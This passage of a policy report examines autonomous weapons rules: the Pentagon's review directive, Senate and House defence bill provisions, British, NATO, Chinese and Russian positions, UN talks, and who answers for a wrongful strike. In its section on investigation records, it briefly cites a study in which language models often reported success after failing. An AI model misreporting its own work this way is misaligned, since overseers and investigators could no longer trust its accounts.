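| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the equipment, doctrine and training make it possible |
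| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Faults | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Engineers can correct the software quickly, and someone is monitoring for new problems |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided they attack equipment and not people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are exempt too. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Engineers may update the software every week, so someone has to decide which updates count as substantial.

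The second review does not cover experiments, because the U.S. Department of Defense defines fielding as operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Formal development usually begins only after a preliminary design review, so a company could build and demonstrate a prototype like the drones at Camp Blanding before any of the three officials had to examine it. That is reasonable for a trial against inflatable tanks, but the army may already have built its plans around the weapon by the time the officials see it.

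The review's effectiveness is hard to judge. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* treats the lack of applicants as perhaps the strongest evidence that the review was demanding. This evidence is weak, because the services could also have avoided the review by having operators select the targets or by using an exemption. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

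The defence bill for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report to the congressional defence committees that lists every lethal autonomous weapon approved under the directive, with dates (DefenseScoop, 2024). The first report was due by the end of 2025. Committee members can use the reports to ask about a doubtful approval, but outsiders still can't count the approvals or refusals.

### The Senate committee's text

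In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the features a system would need.

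| Senate requirement | What it could mean for the armed aircraft over the road |
|---|---|
| Human supervision | An operator can follow what the aircraft is doing |
| A way to intervene or terminate | The operator can call off an attack |
| A fail-safe that enables manual control | A person can fly the aircraft if the software fails |
| Adequate monitoring data | The console shows the target, the aircraft's status and the age of the picture |
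| Records of target-selection data and logic | Investigators can work out why the software chose a vehicle |

These requirements are stricter than the directive, which allows senior officials to approve weapons that nobody can supervise after launch. Their effect depends on whether they apply to the equipment or to each mission, and lawmakers should specify which. If supervision only has to be possible by design, an aircraft with a radio complies even while an enemy is jamming the radio, but if an operator must be able to supervise every attack, the aircraft has to hold fire when the link fails.

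Manual control may be a less helpful fail-safe than it sounds, because it requires more of an operator than any other intervention. A "hold" command would often be safer.

The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds. Liang notes that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but not from choosing its targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft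 would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

Much of the committee's text follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill requires a review before prototyping as well as before formal development, which would involve the officials earlier. It also covers AI capabilities, not just autonomous weapons, and requires that analysts, like commanders and operators, be able to exercise judgement. This wider coverage partly addresses the worry at CSIS that the dangerous decisions are moving from the munition into targeting software.

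Other senators focused on accountability. Adam Schiff's proposed *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the Pentagon to set clear chain-of-command rules for each covered system within 90 days and identify accountable individuals. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons whose AI recommends or ranks targets. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it.

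In a letter about the White House's 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive, Senator Gallego warned that a friendly-fire incident could lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. The bills mostly leave it to testers to address this danger.

### The negotiated bill of December 2026

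The House bill directed the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but left more of the details to the department. An early subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so a shared incident record had some support in both chambers.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own June bill and the version the House passed in July. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research. They include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, standards for autonomous defences against small drones and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. None of their section headings mentions human judgement,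 senior review or records of target selection.

The negotiators may still have kept those rules. The House subcommittee had placed its policy update and incident programme in Title XV, on cyberspace, so whether the Senate's framework survives depends on the later titles. The June draft is good evidence of what the Senate committee wanted, but commanders can't treat it as a list of legal duties. Both chambers also have to pass the negotiated bill before it can become law.

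The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the next steps towards setting it up.

### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

The United States could adopt most of Britain's policy without changing how its weapons work, although the British position sounds firmer than the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), published by the Ministry of Defence, opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. That involvement can come at many points, including design and testing, and the ministry doesn't require someone to approve each attack.

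NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence commits its members to lawful use, clear human responsibility, traceability and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles apply to all military AI, including software that schedules lorries, so they give little guidance on a particular weapon. They may be most useful in joint operations, where allies need to know which country's officer is responsible for a shared system.

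China has called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition is very narrow. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks covers only weapons that are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. In 2022 China separated unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones, which remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time. The aircraft over the road would fall outside the 2018 definition because it has an "off" command, even if that command would arrive half a second too late.

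Russia argues that existing law is enough and has opposed a binding treaty. In its papers for the talks, it accepts that people should keep control and that limits on targets, time and area are among the ways to do this. But it wants each state to choose its own methods, and it rejects "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no basis in law.

All four positions require people to stay responsible or in control, so they overlap more than one would expect from their votes. They differ mainly on whether anyone outside the armed force may specify what that requires. Official statements also provide little evidence of actual conduct, as the uncertainty over Russia's V2U drone illustrates.

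### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members normally decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to a machine. They also agreed that such weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

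A growing number of states and private organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned for ethical reasons, while some American defence leaders think competitors may compel the United States to develop them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on the subject in December 2023, with Russia among the four against, but such votes can't bind states to a treaty against their will.

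The experts' draft would have states prohibit weapons that they can't use in line with the law of war, and regulate the rest by requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American "judgment" with the "control" that many other states prefer. "Context-appropriate" allows different arrangements for a ship's automatic gun and a drone over a village, but it also leaves states plenty of room to disagree.

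The draft's proposed limits are more useful than the phrase. They cover the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and the scale of the operation. The commander set much the same limits for the armed aircraft, so an army that writes careful orders would already do part of what the rules would require. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed stricter limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that others operate only where civilians aren't present, which the aircraft over the road would clearly break.

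On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

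Even nonbinding rules could affect what armies buy and how they train, particularly in states that want to operate with allies. A binding treaty would have more influence, but compliance would be hard to verify because an aircraft might carry the same cameras, radio and missiles whether or not its software could select targets. Inspectors would have to see the software and records of its use, which armed forces have strong reasons to keep secret.

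### Human control or human command

Many campaigners and governments in Geneva want a rule based on *meaningful human control*, a term the British organisation Article 36 popularised from 2013. People who use it generally mean that someone must understand a weapon well enough to foresee its effects, and be able to direct or stop it. Hepworth and colleagues instead propose *meaningful human command*, in which a commander states an intent, sets bounds, checks that the machine is suitable and answers for the result through the chain of command, but may leave local decisions to the machine.

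The first argument for command over supervision is that a veto can come too late and an enemy can jam the radio. Officers have also never controlled most of what their subordinates do. Societies hold them responsible for the orders they gave, the people they chose and the discipline they enforced. It therefore seems inconsistent to demand constant control over a machine that may follow its limits more reliably than a frightened soldier would.

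Supporters of human control can reply that command works partly because subordinates are people. A soldier who sees a family step out of an armoured vehicle can hold fire. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, and can be tried if they obey it. When a machine replaces the soldier, the commander's order stays the same but the soldier's judgement is lost. Tighter limits on the machine can partly make up for this, but only in situations the commander foresaw.

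Supporters of command can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and few people consider that a failure of human control. The comparison suits a missile that flies to a vehicle the operator picked, but it suits an aircraft that picks its own target poorly, because a gun crew knows where it aimed the shell, while the aircraft's commander knows only what kind of target it may attack.

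In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for control that don't depend on a person having a button to press. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. If the last villagers leave at three and the aircraft still attacks at four, it fails the tracking condition because the reason for attacking no longer exists. If nobody involved understood that it couldn't detect the evacuation, it fails the tracing condition too.

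This version of control is close to what Hepworth and colleagues want from command, since both allow a machine to act without constant supervision. The two positions differ in practice over weapons that choose targets when nobody can stop them. Command is enough where the commander can predict what the weapon will hit, as with a ship's narrow rule for firing at missiles, but the armed aircraft over the road also needs control.

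Wording can also hide a reduction in supervision. The Pentagon's call for the second Swarm Forge event combined human command with minimal intervention by operators. This can work if commanders set narrow bounds and know the software's weaknesses. If they don't, their only role is to sign the launch order.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose the armed aircraft destroys a minibus with a family inside, after its software classified the bus as an armoured car. Under the directive this is an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Several people and bodies may be held responsible for the strike, each for something different.

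| Who | What they could answer for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approving the attack without looking, or ignoring a warning | May have had too little time or information |
| Commander | Sending an unsuitable aircraft, or setting careless limits | A mistake is often not a crime |
| Developer | Hiding a known fault, or exaggerating test results | Courts may reject wartime claims, and the evidence may be secret |
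| State | The strike itself, if it broke international law | Victims often have no court that can hear the case |

*Command responsibility* is narrower in law than in ordinary speech. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States, China and Russia haven't joined the court, but similar principles appear in other law. The doctrine assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which an aircraft can't do.

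The commander would therefore have to answer for their own decision to use the weapon. The Pentagon's law of war manual supports this view, stating that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. But to convict the commander of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove that the commander meant to attack civilians or knew that the attack would hit them. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, which might cover an officer who ignored test results showing that the software confused minibuses with armoured cars. An honest or merely careless mistake would probably not be a war crime.

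Civilians can be killed without anyone facing criminal charges even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Many people saw this as a failure of accountability.

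Suing the developer is also difficult. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat. A developer may therefore face more pressure from losing contracts than from lawsuits.

Contracts also affect how much a developer can do to prevent misuse. According to Liang, the defence secretary ordered a policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against it. When the military insists on deciding every use, it takes on more of the responsibility for bad choices,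 but the developer still has to be honest about what the model can't do.

A state can be responsible for its forces' unlawful acts even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In principle, this makes the state the most dependable source of compensation, though states often pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but it denied legal liability. The money helped the families, but it came eight years after the shootdown, and no officer had to explain the decision to fire as a condition of the settlement.

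### The responsibility gap and its critics

Some philosophers think autonomous weapons create a deeper problem than a lack of courts or evidence. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can't fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

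Sparrow considers everyone who might be held responsible for an attack on the minibus. The programmers didn't choose this target, and they may have warned that the software would sometimes choose badly. The commander didn't choose it either, and couldn't have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer or repent. Sparrow concludes that if a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, it is wrong to use such weapons.

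The argument is strongest against weapons that nobody understands, but it leaves out the decision to use one. A person who releases a dangerous animal in a market is responsible for the injuries even though they can't predict whom it will bite. Similarly, a commander who knows an aircraft may confuse buses with armoured cars is responsible for sending it over a busy road. Unpredictability can increase a person's responsibility because it gives them a reason not to act.

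Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has taken proper care. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons with other engineered products, for which societies accept a certain rate of failure. If a government has good reason to accept one wrong attack in 1,000, and its forces carry out 5,000 attacks, we should expect about five wrong ones even if engineers, commanders and operators all do their jobs. In Simpson and Müller's view, perhaps nobody deserves blame for any one of these, and this doesn't make the weapon unacceptable.

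The reply works only if someone is accountable for the accepted rate. People who drive over a bridge share its benefits and can vote for those who regulate it, whereas the family in the minibus had no say and gained nothing from the aircraft. A force that relies on this argument should therefore name the official who accepted the rate, publish as much of the reasoning as it safely can, and compensate victims without making them prove negligence. Sparrow's objection would still stand for someone who thinks every death needs a guilty person, but human warfare doesn't meet that standard either.

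### Blaming the nearest operator

Investigators can usually find someone to blame, but they may choose the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the wrongly blamed operator a *moral crumple zone* in an article of that name (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the machine and the organisation behind it.

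A nominal veto creates this risk. If the operator of the armed aircraft couldn't have stopped the attack in time, the record will still show that a trained person was watching, had a working button and didn't press it. The commander and the manufacturer can then both describe the event as human error, although the people who made the error were those who approved a 12-second window.

Assurances that a human is always in the loop can have the same effect if nobody asks what that human can do. Naming an accountable person for each system, as the *HALO Act* proposes, would help only if that person is senior enough to refuse an unsafe weapon and has access to the test results. A junior officer with the title but no authority would be easy to blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

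Some operators are at fault. An operator who approves an attack without looking at an image that clearly shows a minibus has failed at the job, and so has one who switches off an alarm because it is annoying. Investigators have to establish what the operator could see, how long they had and what they could have changed, then compare the operator's actions with what a competent person would have done in the same circumstances.

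### What an investigation needs to know

All of these judgements require records. The directive requires technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, and the Pentagon's ethical principles require AI to be traceable, but neither lists what a weapon must record for each attack. The Senate committee's phrase, "target selection data and logic", is a better starting point. For the minibus, investigators would need at least the following.

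| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| The order, the limits and every change to them | Whether the aircraft had permission to attack there and then |
| Software version, confidence threshold and who last changed it | Whether someone had altered the aircraft since its tests |
| Original sensor data | Whether a competent person would have seen a minibus |
| The software's classification and the alternatives it rejected | Whether the error came from the sensor or the software |
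| Warnings, overrides and the reasons people gave | Whether someone knew of the problem and went ahead |
| Commands, with the times of sending, receipt and effect | Whether the operator tried to stop the attack |
| Training, test results and the approval to field the aircraft | Whether the operator and commander had been told its weaknesses |

The clocks on the aircraft and the console need to be synchronised regularly, and the records should show when this was last done. In the veto example, the missile launched half a second before the veto took effect. If the two clocks differed by two seconds, investigators couldn't tell whether the operator's command had arrived late or the aircraft had failed to act on it.

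A munition usually destroys its own records when it explodes, so it has to send them before impact or leave a copy with the aircraft that launched it. Jamming may block the transmission. A force that lets a munition pick a target without a communications link, and keeps no copy of the data the munition used, accepts that it may never be able to explain a mistake.

Investigators should also be wary of explanations that software generates after the event. Ramos Silva and Burke's language models often reported success after failing, and a fluent account of why a model chose the minibus could be just as wrong. Engineers can use the original inputs, outputs and settings to rerun the decision and see whether the error happens again. The unit that carried out the strike shouldn't be able to edit these records.

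Unlike a single investigation, an incident repository that includes near misses can help show whether wrong attacks are rising because the software is making more errors or because operators are catching fewer of them. Suppose the software misidentifies a vehicle on 20 of 1,000 missions, and operators catch 18 of the errors. The repository would contain all 20 cases, while a list of wrong attacks would contain only two. If operators later became busier and caught only half the errors, wrong attacks would rise from two to ten even though the software was no worse. Without the near misses, engineers might spend months looking for a fault in the software when the unit needed more operators.

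The repository also has to record how often forces use each system, including uneventful missions. Even then, a commander who saw only a short record with no wrong attacks could easily believe an unsafe weapon was safe. A weapon that made a wrong attack on 3% of its missions would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 missions without one (0.97¹⁰⁰).
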